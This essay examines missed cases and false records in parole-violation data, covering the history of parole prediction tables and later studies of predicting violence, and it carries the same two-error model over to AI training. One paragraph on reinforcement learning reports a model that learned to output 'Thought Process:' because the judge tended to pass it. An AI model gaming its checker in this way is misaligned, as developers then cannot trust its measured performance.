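# Label error and political disagreement, from parole prediction to AI objectives

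## The two ways a recorded outcome can be wrong

Parole is the early release of a prisoner on conditions, and the penalty for breaking them is a return to prison. In the 1920s American researchers, including the sociologist Ernest Burgess, began using the files of past parolees to estimate how likely the next one was to fail. Courts, jails and parole boards now do much the same with risk assessment instruments, which turn facts such as age and past convictions into an estimated chance of failure. Every such tool needs a list of who failed, which comes from official files. Suppose two men are paroled on the same day. One burgles a house a month later and nobody finds out. The other commits no crime but misses an appointment with his parole officer, and the parole board sends him back to prison. The files record the burglar as a success and the other man as a failure.

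The board wanted to know whether each man would commit a new crime. That is the target, the thing people want a system to predict or achieve. Nobody can observe it for every parolee, so the builders of a scoring tool use a proxy label, something they can count, such as an arrest or a return to prison. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, describe the same substitution in medicine, where hospitals look for the patients in greatest need but often have data only on what each patient's care cost.

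In a missed case, such as the burglar's, an event happened but was not recorded. A false record shows an event that did not happen. The file of the man who missed his appointment becomes a false record when someone reads his return to prison as a sign of new crime. He did miss the appointment, so the file is accurate for an official who only wants to know whether parolees keep the rules. A wrongful arrest is a more straightforward false record of crime.

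Breaches like his, which break a rule of parole or probation but are not crimes, are called technical violations. Some violations recorded as technical, however, also involve alleged crimes. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), a review of how American agencies measure reoffending, cites a study of more than 265,000 parole violations recorded as technical in California in 2003 and 2004. Only 35% consisted of noncriminal conduct, while the other 65% involved alleged violations of the state's penal code. An analyst who deletes every technical violation to avoid counting people who did nothing worse than skip a meeting will therefore also discard some real crimes.

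Witmer (1927) described the same difficulty in *Some Factors in Success or Failure on Parole*, a study of men paroled from Wisconsin's state prison and its reformatory. A parolee had to keep an approved job, avoid "evil companions," obey the law and not drink, and his sponsor, usually his employer, certified each month that he had behaved. Witmer noted that success meant "not being caught not abiding by the rules." Drunkenness was the offense for about 40% of the men returned to the prison, and only 19 men in nearly twenty years were returned there for a new crime. Across both institutions, 2 to 3% of all parolees were returned for new crimes, and Witmer concluded that the public outcry against parole was unwarranted.

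Witmer also anticipated the objection that many parolees commit crimes nobody detects. Witmer replied that for statistical purposes a crime becomes a crime only on detection, and that police probably watched parolees at least as closely as anyone else. The first claim replaces the target, crimes committed, with the proxy label, crimes detected. That works for compiling prison statistics but doesn't help a householder worried about burglary. The second is a factual claim that could be checked.

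How much such errors matter depends partly on the sentencing law. Under an indeterminate sentence, the judge sets a range or a maximum, and a parole board later picks the release date. The board's forecast can then determine how many years a person serves, and an error in the files used for the forecast can lengthen or shorten that time. Wisconsin had no indeterminate sentencing law in Witmer's day.

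### Errors of the label and errors of the prediction

Researchers often call missed cases "false negatives" and false records "false positives," but these terms have an older use for errors in prediction. An instrument gives each person a score, and officials flag as high-risk anyone who scores above a threshold they choose. In this older use, a false positive is someone who was flagged but would not have offended, and a false negative is someone who was not flagged but goes on to offend.

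Suppose the instrument flags the undetected burglar. He is not arrested, so an evaluator working from the files marks the flag as a false positive, although the prediction was right and the error is in the label. If the instrument instead clears him, the evaluator counts a mistaken prediction as correct. For the man who missed his appointment, the evaluator would count a correct decision to clear him as an error and a mistaken flag as correct.

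Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call people like the burglar "hidden recidivists." An instrument's real error rates depend on how these people scored. If most scored above the threshold, many apparent false positives were correct predictions; if most scored below it, the instrument missed more reoffenders than the records show. An evaluator generally cannot tell which from arrest data alone. For their main results, Fogliato and colleagues assume that false arrests never happen, which they call implausible in practice but adopt to simplify the exposition. This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but it excludes cases like the man with the missed appointment.

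Calibration does not help either, because it is measured against the recorded outcome. An instrument is calibrated when people with the same score have the recorded outcome equally often, whatever their group. If the instrument estimates a 23% risk for people with a given score, and 23 of every 100 of them are recorded as failures, its calibration is perfect even if 40% actually reoffend. Calibration can also hide differential detection, a detection rate that differs between groups.

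### From the recorded rate to the true rate

Four quantities are enough to describe the problem. Let *p* be the true rate, the share of parolees who commit a new crime; this is the base rate, the share of a population in which the event occurs. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those offenders who end up on file as failures. Let *f* be the rate of false records, the share of non-offenders who end up on file as failures anyway. The recorded failure rate *r* then has two parts:

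r = d·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 1,000 parolees have a true reoffending rate of 40%, a detection rate of 50% and a false-record rate of 5%. The authorities detect 200 of the 400 offenders and wrongly record 30 of the 600 people who commit no crime as failures. The files therefore contain 230 failures, 30 of them false, and 770 successes, 200 of whom are undetected offenders. The recorded rate is 23%, compared with a true rate of 40%.

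The calculation also runs backward. Collecting the terms in *p* gives r = f + (d − f)·p, and rearranging gives

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

With the figures above, that is 0.18 divided by 0.45, or 40% again. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in the same few lines and apply it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. Rapid tests found HIV in 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. Results from a separate comparison with a laboratory test implied that the rapid test caught about 94% of infections and wrongly reported infection in about 3% of uninfected women. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By these estimates, false positives outnumbered true positives even though the test was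 a good one, because so few of the women were infected.

The base rate matters in the same way for parole. If *d* stays at 50% and *f* at 5%, but only 100 of the 1,000 parolees offend, there are 50 true records of failure and 45 false ones, so nearly half the people recorded as failures did not offend. At these values, the recorded rate understates reoffending when the true rate is above about 9% and overstates it when the true rate is below that. Critics who say the records overstate reoffending and critics who say they understate it could therefore both be right, about different populations or different offenses.

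### Why the argument is hard to settle

Someone who has only the files knows *r* but none of the other terms in the equation. A recorded rate of 23% fits the worked example, but it fits two very different situations equally well.

| For 1,000 parolees, 230 of them on file as failures | Detection rate | False-record rate | True rate | False records | Hidden offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 50% | 5% | 40% | 30 | 200 |
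| Low detection, no false records | 30% | 0% | 77% | 0 | 537 |
| Full detection, many false records | 100% | 10% | 14% | 86 | 0 |

The same number of parolees are recorded as failures in both cases. In the first, detection is low and more than three-quarters of parolees reoffend, so a board that trusts the files will release many people it would have wanted to keep in prison. In the second, detection is complete but false records are common. One parolee in seven reoffends, and more than a third of those recorded as failures committed no new crime, so a board that trusts the files will hold people who were never going to offend.

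Edwards and colleagues point out that some combinations of error rates could not have produced the observed figure. If offenders are more likely than non-offenders to be on the list, a recorded rate of 23% requires a false-record rate (*f*) of at most 23% and a detection rate (*d*) of at least 23%. These limits exclude very little, since they allow anything from no parolee reoffending, with every record false, to every parolee reoffending. If *d* equals *f*, the formula gives no answer, because whether a person is on the list then has no connection with what the person did.

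Epidemiologists estimate error rates by checking a sample against a better test. Edwards and colleagues write that when no such check is available, epidemiologists can build their beliefs about the error rates into the analysis or try a range of plausible values. Crime has no laboratory test, and the available evidence is patchy.

Some evidence suggests that detection is low. Victims reported about 30% of property crimes to the police in 2024, and 41% of burglaries and trespasses, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), a summary of the national survey of crime victims. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that police cleared 17.4% of reported property crimes, mostly by arrest. The two sources cover different years and count somewhat different things, but multiplying the overall reporting rate by the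 clearance rate suggests that police identify a suspect in perhaps one property crime in twenty.

That is a rate per crime, but *d* is a rate per person. If each theft carries an independent 5% chance of arrest, a parolee who steals once has a 5% chance of appearing in the records, and one who steals ten times has a 40% chance. So the detection rate among parolees depends on how often those who offend do so, which nobody observes either. Although a low clearance rate is good evidence that many crimes go undetected, it is much weaker evidence that many offenders do.

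The National Academies conclude that nobody knows whether false positives or false negatives are the larger problem in estimates that use official records. They report that, of the people who left prison in 34 states in 2012, 70.8% were arrested within five years, 54.4% were convicted, and 45.8% went back to prison. Counting convictions instead of arrests would avoid some false records of innocent people, but it would also miss some guilty people who escaped conviction because a witness would not testify or a prosecutor dropped the charge. State repositories also lack the final outcome of about 30% of arrests, so an arrest can stay in the count after the authorities have dropped the case.

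Records of serious crimes may be less open to dispute. People's own accounts of their arrests and convictions match the records fairly well, especially for felonies, and the National Academies take this as a sign that misclassification of serious offenses is comparatively rare. Less is known about drug possession and other minor charges. Comparing people's accounts with the records is also better at revealing false or missing entries than at finding crimes for which nobody was arrested.

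A record can contain both kinds of error. Lageson and Stewart compared commercial background checks with the charges that people actually had. The University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* reports that more than half the participants had at least one charge on their check that was not theirs, and about 90% had at least one real charge missing. Many participants therefore had both errors. These were private companies' copies of criminal records, so the figures don't estimate *d* or *f* for parole.

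### Whose errors, and whose fears

Anyone who runs a parole system or votes on one has to act on some belief about *d* and *f*, and the files are consistent with a wide range of beliefs. The claim to test against the history is that people's politics predicts which belief they hold. Critics on the right tend to assume that detection is low, so that crimes are missing from the files and the system is too lenient. Critics on the left tend to think the system is too harsh because they assume the files contain false records of failure.

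The claim could fail if people on the left regularly emphasize undetected crimes, such as rape or wage theft, and people on the right regularly emphasize false accusations. The kind of offense, or sympathy for the accused, would then explain their fears better than a general political leaning.

Fear of an error also combines a belief about how often it happens with a judgment about how much harm it does. Two people could accept every figure in the 1,000-parolee example and still disagree, because one worries about the 200 undetected offenders and the other about the 30 people wrongly on the list. Better measurement would not help resolve that disagreement, though it might greatly help two people who disagree about *d*.

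Training an AI system has the same structure. In reinforcement learning, one common method, a language model produces many answers to a question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the kind of answer that passed more likely. The target is a correct answer, and the proxy label is the checker's mark. A correct answer that the checker rejects is a missed case, and a wrong answer that it passes is a false record, which here rewards the model instead of harming a parolee. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, sets out the same two-error model and collects measured rates. On one set of mathematics problems, a checker that applied fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If 40% of a model's answers were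 correct, the formula would give a pass rate of 36% with the rules and 54% with the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct such scores, which is possible because people can mark a sample of the answers by hand. Parole boards have no such answer key. AI developers have a different difficulty because training pushes a model toward whatever the checker passes. In one case described in *Checking the Checkers*, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judge was prone to accept.

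## Parole tables and their critics, 1923 to 1950

In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, compared men who had succeeded on parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who had failed. He concluded that none of the sixty-odd facts available on each man would help the parole board choose better. Hornell Hart, a child welfare researcher in Iowa, replied within the year that the board could halve its violation rate by using those facts scientifically. Warner had compared the two groups by eye, but Hart ran statistical tests and found that many of the differences were too large to attribute to chance. He proposed giving each prisoner a score and telling the board what share of past parolees with similar scores had violated parole. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) dates statistical risk assessment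 to Hart's reply.

Hart never built the instrument, but Ernest Burgess did five years later, because of a scandal. In 1926 prisoners escaping from an Illinois prison killed a deputy warden, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles for cash and political favors. The governor appointed a commission to examine the parole system, and Burgess, who taught sociology at the University of Chicago, wrote the part of its 1928 report on who succeeded and who failed. He began with the two ways he thought people in Illinois pictured the paroled man, either as a vicious criminal bent on revenge or as a widow's only son who had gone wrong in a moment of weakness. Most prisoners, he wrote, fell somewhere in between.

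### One point for each favorable fact

Schuessler (1955) described Burgess's method in *Parole Prediction*, a review of the field's first thirty years. Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, a thousand from each of three Illinois prisons, and sorted them by 21 factors, such as type of offense, number of associates and nationality. He calculated the share of men in each category who had violated parole, and gave a man one point for each of his categories in which that share was below the overall rate. For example, if 28% of all parolees had violated but only 20% of the married ones, every married man got a point. Burgess then grouped the men by their total points and counted the violators in each group. This produced an experience table, similar to a life insurer's table of deaths by age, which a parole board could use to see how earlier men with about as many points as an applicant had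 done.

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, who were building their own tables at Harvard, objected that each factor counted for one point, however well or poorly it separated violators from other parolees. In practice this seems to have mattered little. George Vold, who had studied at Chicago, scored Minnesota parolees with and without weights, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92.

The choice of factors mattered more. Those that Stevenson and Cox list include race or nationality, "mental age," a psychiatric personality type, and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. Nearly all of them described the prisoner as he was at sentencing. Only his record of punishments in prison could reflect any change since then. A board that used the score to judge whether a man had reformed was therefore using a number that could hardly change after he was sentenced.

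Schuessler reprints the original table, whose nine groups add up to 1,000 men.

| Favorable points | Men | Minor violators | Major violators | All violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | none | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
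| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

Violation rates ranged from 1.5% to 76% across the groups, but most men were in groups well above the lowest rate. About 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so a board that predicted success for everybody would have been wrong about 285 times. If the board had instead predicted failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer, the only groups in which most men violated, it would have made 243 errors, about 15% fewer. In 1949, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made this kind of comparison for 22 published tables, and Schuessler reports that the average improvement was 16%.

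Even that modest figure measures success at predicting what the files recorded. In 1934 Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, asked inmates for their hunches about how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950 Ohlin and Richard Lawrence could check 110 of these cases, and the hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's method. But if an inmate rightly guessed that a man would go back to burglary, and nobody caught the man, Ohlin and Lawrence counted the guess as a mistake.

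### What counted as a violation

Major violations rise steadily as the points fall. Minor violations rise, dip and rise again, and only 3 of the 25 men in the lowest group were minor violators. Across the whole table, roughly 112 of the 285 violators, about four in ten, were minor ones. Counting minor violations makes a practical difference in the middle of the table, where most decisions are hard. The largest group had seven to nine points, and a board member looking up a man in that group would find a 44% chance of failure in the last column and a 29% chance in the column for major violations.

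Schuessler reprints the two terms without defining them. The best contemporary guide to what they could have covered is *The Parole Violation Rate* (1937) by Van Vechten, a sociologist who had been an actuary at the Illinois State Penitentiary. Every parole authority counted a new crime as a violation. Van Vechten sorted the other usual rules by purpose. Some kept a parolee from temptation by forbidding him to ride in cars, visit pool halls, mix with people who had criminal records or be on the streets after nine at night. Others made him easier to watch by forbidding him to cross a county line or move house without permission. He might also need permission to marry, to protect the person he wanted to marry, and some authorities protected him from exploitation by insisting that his job be genuine and his wage fair. Van Vechten described Illinois's rules as "rather comprehensive and detailed."

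If the minor violators were mostly men who broke rules like these, the total column was a better guide to who would be troublesome to supervise than to who would commit a new crime. Burgess's method would work equally well for predicting either outcome, since it needs only a list of failures, but the same factors might not predict both.

The contents of parole files also depended on how many officers supervised parolees. The *Report on Penal Institutions, Probation and Parole* (1931), by the federal National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, usually called the Wickersham Commission, describes eighteen states that tried to keep in touch with parolees only by letter and fourteen that had no parole officers. Elsewhere an officer might supervise 300 or 800 men, and one had 2,000. The commission wrote that under paper supervision parolees seldom went back to prison unless they were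 caught committing a new crime. Files kept this way would contain few false records of violations and omit a great many violations that did occur.

Wisconsin is a partial exception. Witmer found only one parole officer at each institution there, yet most of the men returned had committed no new crime, and many had only left their jobs. This is likely because sponsors reported monthly, and an employer would notice a worker's absence sooner than he would learn of a burglary. Illinois had a large staff of full-time agents. The same men could have had quite different violation rates in Illinois, in Wisconsin and in a state that relied on letters.

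Witmer's remark that success on parole meant not being caught also applied to comparisons within a single state. Farmers and farm laborers made up 23% of the successful parolees from Wisconsin's prison and 5% of the failures. Witmer thought it might be easier to obey the law in the country, or that the chance of being caught might be smaller there.

Burgess's scoring rule does not distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that 30% of parolees reoffend in each of two neighborhoods of equal size, and that the police catch 40% of the offenders in one and 80% in the other. The recorded rates are then 12% and 24%, against 18% overall. Every man from the lightly policed neighborhood earns a point and nobody from the other one does, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Every record in this example is true, so the distortion comes entirely from missed cases. It harms the men from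 the more heavily policed neighborhood.

The Illinois tables used factors open to this problem. Stevenson and Cox note that Burgess's working papers divided neighborhoods into nine categories, two of which named Black districts. In 1931 Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, applied the method to 3,000 youths paroled from the state reformatory at Pontiac. He gave each youth "white marks" for favorable facts and "black marks" for unfavorable ones, which included being Black and coming from or returning to a Black community. No one could tell from parole files alone how much of the difference in recorded violations came from conduct and how much from closer watching.

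### Illinois's results and the Chicago newspapers

Illinois began using the tables in 1933 and remained the only state to do so for decades. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, described three tables then in use. The one at Joliet had 1,000 cases in nine groups, with violation rates from 1.5% to 76%, which matches the 1928 table. Pontiac's had 3,000 cases in twelve groups and Menard's had 2,772 in eighteen, both with rates from 1% to 99%. For each applicant, the board received a statement of how often men in his group had violated parole. It also had a psychiatrist's report, his criminal history, a report on the job and home awaiting him, and a hearing with him. The parole officer also got a copy of the prediction, and Burgess thought the officer's job was to prove it wrong.

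Burgess was speaking to the American Prison Association at a time when parole needed defending. Chicago papers had recently run editorials with titles such as "Sloppy Parole" and "Reform Parole or Abolish It." One editorial listed five crimes committed by paroled convicts in three days and described them as the old story of criminals "turned loose to carry on."

These editors were angry about an error of prediction, the board's release of men who went on to offend. They were not claiming that official figures hide crime, since the five crimes the paper listed were already known. Burgess complained that newspapers reported parole failures but never successes, so readers could not tell whether five crimes in three days was a lot for the number of men on parole. He thought the papers' interest was reasonable and proposed to answer them with statistics.

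Burgess compared actual violations with the number that the tables predicted. At one institution, more than 1,000 men released under the current board had violated parole 24.4% less often than expected. At another, violations were 40% below expectation, but he found that this was partly because the board had been choosing men from the low-risk groups. After he corrected for that, violations were still 18.8% below expectation, and 34.2% below among poor and bad risks. He concluded that, as measured by violations, the people of Illinois had been better protected in the last three years than at any time in the past twelve.

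Suppose the table led Burgess to expect 100 violations at the second institution and only 60 happened. If 60 is 18.8% below the corrected expectation, the corrected expectation was about 74. Choosing better risks therefore accounts for about 26 of the 40 fewer violations than expected, and the other 14 need a different explanation. The reduction of 26 is a fair achievement for the tables if the board was using them to choose, although a board can always lower its violation rate by keeping doubtful cases in prison.

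Burgess attributed the fall in the recorded violation rate to better supervision and a generally more efficient justice system, but did not mention undetected violations. In the formula r = d·p + f·(1 − p), the recorded rate *r* can fall because fewer men offend (*p*), because the authorities detect fewer of those who do (*d*), or because they record fewer men who committed no crime (*f*). Months later, Van Vechten pointed out that rules protect nobody unless officers enforce them, and that better enforcement raises the number of detected violations. He thought a very low violation rate meant either misrepresentation or a state that made little use of parole. He guessed that 50 to 60% would be about normal for a system run as well as conditions allowed. By that standard, the 28.5% in Burgess's original table was low, and shorter paroles and looser rules could explain that as easily as good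 behavior could.

Supervision can therefore lower or raise the recorded violation rate. A good officer helps a man keep his job and stay out of trouble, which lowers *p*, and also notices when he doesn't, which raises *d*. If supervision in Illinois had improved as Burgess believed, the true fall in offending may have been larger than the recorded one. If officers had instead grown readier to overlook a late night or a trip across the county line, violations would have fallen with no change in crime. A count of major violations would have helped distinguish these explanations, since officers are less likely to overlook a robbery. Burgess had separated minor from major violators in 1928, but he gave only totals in 1936.

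Burgess also made his comparison before some of the later parolees had committed their violations. Van Vechten put the average period on parole in Illinois at more than three years, and these men had probably been out for three years at most, many of them for much less. Burgess did not say whether he had compared them with the earlier parolees over equal periods.

There is some evidence for a real decline. Burgess reported that the 1935 figures for major crimes known to the Chicago police were the lowest in years. Those counts do not depend on parole officers, although they cover everyone's crimes, not just parolees'. The fall in violations also lasted. In 1938 Illinois adopted a new table based on men paroled between 1925 and 1935. Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, and violations were about 13% below the predictions. Ohlin found the same pattern among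 8,013 men paroled from 1936 through 1944. Schuessler attributed this to large social changes that made parole easier to complete. His explanation is sensible, since the period included the end of the Depression and a war, but both checks relied on recorded violations, so they cannot rule out a change in enforcement. Burgess had good grounds for saying that the newspapers' handful of cases proved little, but his figures were not enough to show that the public was safer, as he claimed.

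### Searching beyond the files

The Gluecks tried to find out what was missing from the files. They chose about 500 men whose parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory had ended in 1921 or 1922, and sent a small team of part-time investigators to trace them and ask about the five years since. A journalist wrote in 1952 that the team had found 95% of the men, some at sea and some as far away as China and Australia. Stevenson and Cox remark that this rate might be hard to believe.

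*The Prediction of Recidivism* (Martin and Barry, 1969), a review of such follow-up studies, gives the number of men as 510 and summarizes how the Gluecks defined failure. A man was a partial failure if he had two convictions for minor offenses, or if he had up to three arrests for minor offenses or two for major ones, without conviction. He was a total failure if he had one conviction for a serious offense, had three or more arrests for serious offenses without conviction, had deserted or been dishonorably discharged from the armed forces, or was wanted by the police. The Gluecks also counted men as total failures if they had committed offenses without being arrested or prosecuted. This last rule was an attempt to recover missed cases, decades before researchers began to survey people about their own undetected crimes.

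By these definitions, 78% of the men failed within five years. The figure reached the public as 80%. Prison officials reacted with disbelief because the reformatory's purpose was to reform young offenders.

The figure has no exact official counterpart, because no board kept track of the men after their parole ended. For the closest comparison, the Wickersham Commission reported that 44.3% of a group of former inmates of the Massachusetts reformatory had received new sentences to penal institutions. These may have been the same men the Gluecks studied. If so, the Gluecks counted about 34 in every 100 men as failures even though they had not gone back to prison or jail under a new sentence.

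That gap contains both kinds of label error. Some of those men had committed crimes that a count of prison sentences would have missed. Others had only an arrest or two against them, and some of those arrests may have been mistaken. Stevenson and Cox add that the Gluecks counted behavior they considered delinquent even when it was not a crime. The Gluecks raised the failure rate both by searching harder and by widening the definition, and the 78% does not show how much each contributed. A narrow definition could still give a high figure at the same institution. In a later study that Martin and Barry review, 60.5% of 311 men released in 1959 from Concord, where the reformatory stood, had returned to some prison within two and a half years.

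A Wisconsin study does isolate the effect of how failure is defined. *After Careers of 424 Paroled Wisconsin Criminals* (Sampson, 1934) followed men from the same prison and reformatory that Witmer had studied, for an average of more than five years after their parole ended. Witmer had found that 12 to 13% of parolees broke parole, but could check what happened afterward only in a central bureau's fingerprint files, which showed that 5 of 229 successful reformatory parolees had entered another large institution. Sampson had more time and more sources, and graded the 424 men in two ways. Under a strict rule, a man failed if he was back in prison, had been arrested for a major offense, drank heavily, could not hold a job, kept bad company, did not support his family or had a reputation for being "no good." By this rule, 48.5% failed. When Sampson added a middle grade of "partial success" for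 men who fell short on some counts but not all, the failure rate dropped to 21.9%.

The change did more than lower the total. It altered which groups looked dangerous.

| Group in Sampson's study | Failed under the strict rule | Failed once partial success was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Country residents | 52.5% | 16.2% |
| City residents | 46.7% | 24.7% |
| Native-born sons of foreign parents | 52.1% | 20.0% |
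| Native-born sons of native parents | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Foreign-born | 36.1% | 17.0% |

Men from the country were the worse risk under the strict rule and the better one under the looser rule. Sons of immigrants showed the same reversal when compared with other native-born men. A scoring system in Burgess's style would have given a point for city residence or taken it away, depending on which definition of failure its builder chose. Sampson also warned that the study relied more on city police records than on rural ones, so unrecorded crimes may partly explain the country men's low rate under the looser rule. Immigrants themselves did better than native-born men of native parents under both rules, which does not fit the common belief of the time that immigrants were unusually criminal.

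The Gluecks concluded from their results that a "deplorable proportion of criminals never reform." They wanted a tribunal of psychiatrists and other experts to replace the judge in sentencing, with power to hold dangerous people for life if necessary. Their later work weakened the case for such a tribunal. They followed the same men for another ten years and found failure rates of 67% and 69.2% in the second and third five-year periods, but only 32.3% of the men persisted in criminal behavior through all fifteen years. The Gluecks suggested that aging accounted for the decline. A tribunal that locked up everyone who failed in the first five years would have confined many men who later stopped.

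### Who feared which error

While the Gluecks argued that official success rates were too high, other scholars argued that crime figures made some groups look worse than they were. Stevenson and Cox, drawing on the historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad, describe a national debate in which Black social scientists held that crime statistics were too unreliable to support any conclusion about the criminal tendencies of Black people or immigrants. William Ogburn and Clark Tibbitts took the opposite view in a confidential 1930 memorandum on organized crime in Chicago. They reported that Italians, Jews and Irish made up 80% of its leaders and that murderers were disproportionately Black, although Tibbitts added that heredity might not be the cause.

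Careful counting could not settle this disagreement, because arrest figures can overstate a group's share of crime in two ways. The police may arrest more innocent people from that group, which produces false records. They may also watch the group more closely and catch more of its real offenders, while missing similar offenders elsewhere. A critic who makes the second argument is objecting to missed cases, which the left is supposed to worry about less than false records, even though people now associate this kind of objection with the left.

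The critics of the 1920s and 1930s did not divide neatly along political lines either. The Gluecks, who looked hardest for hidden failures, were reformers. They wanted the state to step in early in troubled children's lives, and they thought that removing poverty and broken homes from childhood would prevent crime. But they also believed that some people were born with criminal tendencies, and they recommended sterilizing some delinquent women. Both were children of Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe, and unlike the Chicago sociologists, they left race and ethnicity out of their parole table.

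Burgess, who defended parole, belonged to the American Eugenics Society. Stevenson and Cox argue that eugenic ideas about inborn criminal types shaped his instrument, citing its use of factors such as mental age and its near-total reliance on facts already fixed at sentencing. Other historians have treated the Chicago sociologists as opponents of eugenics, and Stevenson and Cox concede that Burgess seldom endorsed biological explanations of crime in his writing. The factors are better evidence of eugenic influence than his membership, because belief in eugenics was widespread among educated Americans at the time. But eugenics cannot explain which error each side of the parole debate feared, since people on both sides held eugenic views. In the 1920s the same reformers often accepted both biological and social explanations of crime, which, as Stevenson and Cox observe, are now associated with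 the right and the left respectively.

The choice of error did little to settle how offenders should be punished. The Wickersham Commission used a high estimate of hidden failure to support a lighter penalty for some offenders and a potentially endless one for others. It accepted the Gluecks' study as conclusive proof that "the reformatory does not reform." Its advisory committee included Bernard Glueck, Sheldon's brother. The committee's chairman, Hastings Hart, was Hornell Hart's father and had proposed confining "defective" offenders in colonies so that they would die out. Yet the commission used the failure of prisons and reformatories to argue for keeping more offenders out of prison on probation. It noted that only 12% of people placed on probation in Massachusetts in 1915 were later committed to an institution there. The comparison with the reformatory's 44.3% is weak because, as the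 commission acknowledged, courts mostly gave probation to people who had committed lesser crimes. The commission also considered a sentence with no limits at all to be the ideal, but did not think parole boards were competent enough yet to administer it.

What each writer was judging seems to predict the error they stressed better than their politics does, although the group is small. Witmer and Van Vechten were defending parole, and both explained why a recorded violation often posed no danger to anyone. The Gluecks were testing whether a reformatory worked, so they looked for failures that its officials had not seen. The newspaper editors wanted fewer releases and could argue for that from known crimes, so they did not need hidden ones.

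Public opinion was also less uniformly severe than the editorials suggest. Van Vechten reported that Illinois prosecutors and judges sent the parole board four requests for leniency for every protest against it. When the courts or the public came to believe that the board was holding men too long, waves of refusals to convict followed, along with waves of convictions for lesser offenses than the defendants had committed. A robber convicted of simple theft for that reason was recorded as a thief and would have been scored as one in the next experience table.

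## Counting the wrongly confined and the undetected, 1960 to 1986

By the 1960s many American states could hold a convicted person long past the ordinary sentence if officials judged him dangerous. Maryland's "defective delinquent" law let a court confine someone indefinitely after a first conviction, sometimes for a fairly minor offense, if a state medical board reported a propensity to crime along with "emotional unbalance" or "intellectual deficiency." Von Hirsch (1972) pointed out in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* that Maryland did not systematically check whether these predictions came true. Checking is hard because a person who stays locked up gets no chance to prove the prediction wrong. A 1966 court case forced such a check on New York.

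### The Baxstrom patients

New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in an institution for the criminally insane after his maximum prison sentence ended, without a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled that this denied him equal protection of the law, and the state moved nearly 1,000 other patients to ordinary mental hospitals. These patients were reputed to be some of the most dangerous in the state. According to Monahan's late-1970s review, *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, the receiving hospitals set up secure wards and taught their staff judo.

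*Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports that the civil hospitals had by then released more than 200 of the Baxstrom patients and certified only seven as too dangerous to stay. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* reports that 26 of the 967 patients went back to such hospitals between 1966 and 1970. Steadman, a sociologist, and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four and a half years and found that only 20% had been assaultive.

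Undetected violence is unlikely to explain much of that low figure. About half the patients were still in civil hospitals after four years, and ward staff notice most assaults. The evidence is less certain for the patients who left. Monahan cites a follow-up of 121 of them over an average of two and a half years. Courts convicted nine of a crime and only one of a violent crime, but violence can occur without leading to a conviction. The patients were also unusual. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) found that 14% had died within four years, which suggests that many were old or ill. The releases are good evidence that New York had held people long after they stopped being dangerous, but weaker evidence about how a 25-year-old robber would behave.

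Cocozza and Steadman then looked for facts that separated the dangerous patients from the rest. Age worked well in combination with a score based on juvenile record, number of arrests, convictions for violence and the seriousness of the original offense. In one group, 17 of the 20 patients arrested for a violent crime were under 50 and had a high score. But among patients under 50 with a high score, there were at least two who were not dangerous for every one who was. Cocozza and Steadman concluded that the best strategy was still to predict that nobody would be dangerous. That follows if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats an unnecessary confinement and an assault as equally bad.

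Their later study was a better test of psychiatrists' predictions, because it recorded them explicitly and had a comparison group. It followed New York defendants who were unfit to stand trial. Two psychiatrists examined each defendant in 1971 or 1972, and they judged 60% of the group dangerous. Over three years, police rearrested 14% of the released "dangerous" defendants and 16% of the others for a violent offense.

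### Predicting something that seldom happens

California's studies had much larger samples and better data, but their results were no more encouraging. In 1972 Ernst Wenk, James Robison and Gerald Smith published three studies of violence among people released by the state. In one, officials had used case histories and psychiatric reports to label about a fifth of more than 7,000 parolees potentially aggressive. Over the following year, the rate of violent crime was 3.1 per 1,000 in that group and 2.8 per 1,000 among the other parolees. By Monahan's count, officials had wrongly labeled 326 people potentially aggressive for each person they had labeled correctly.

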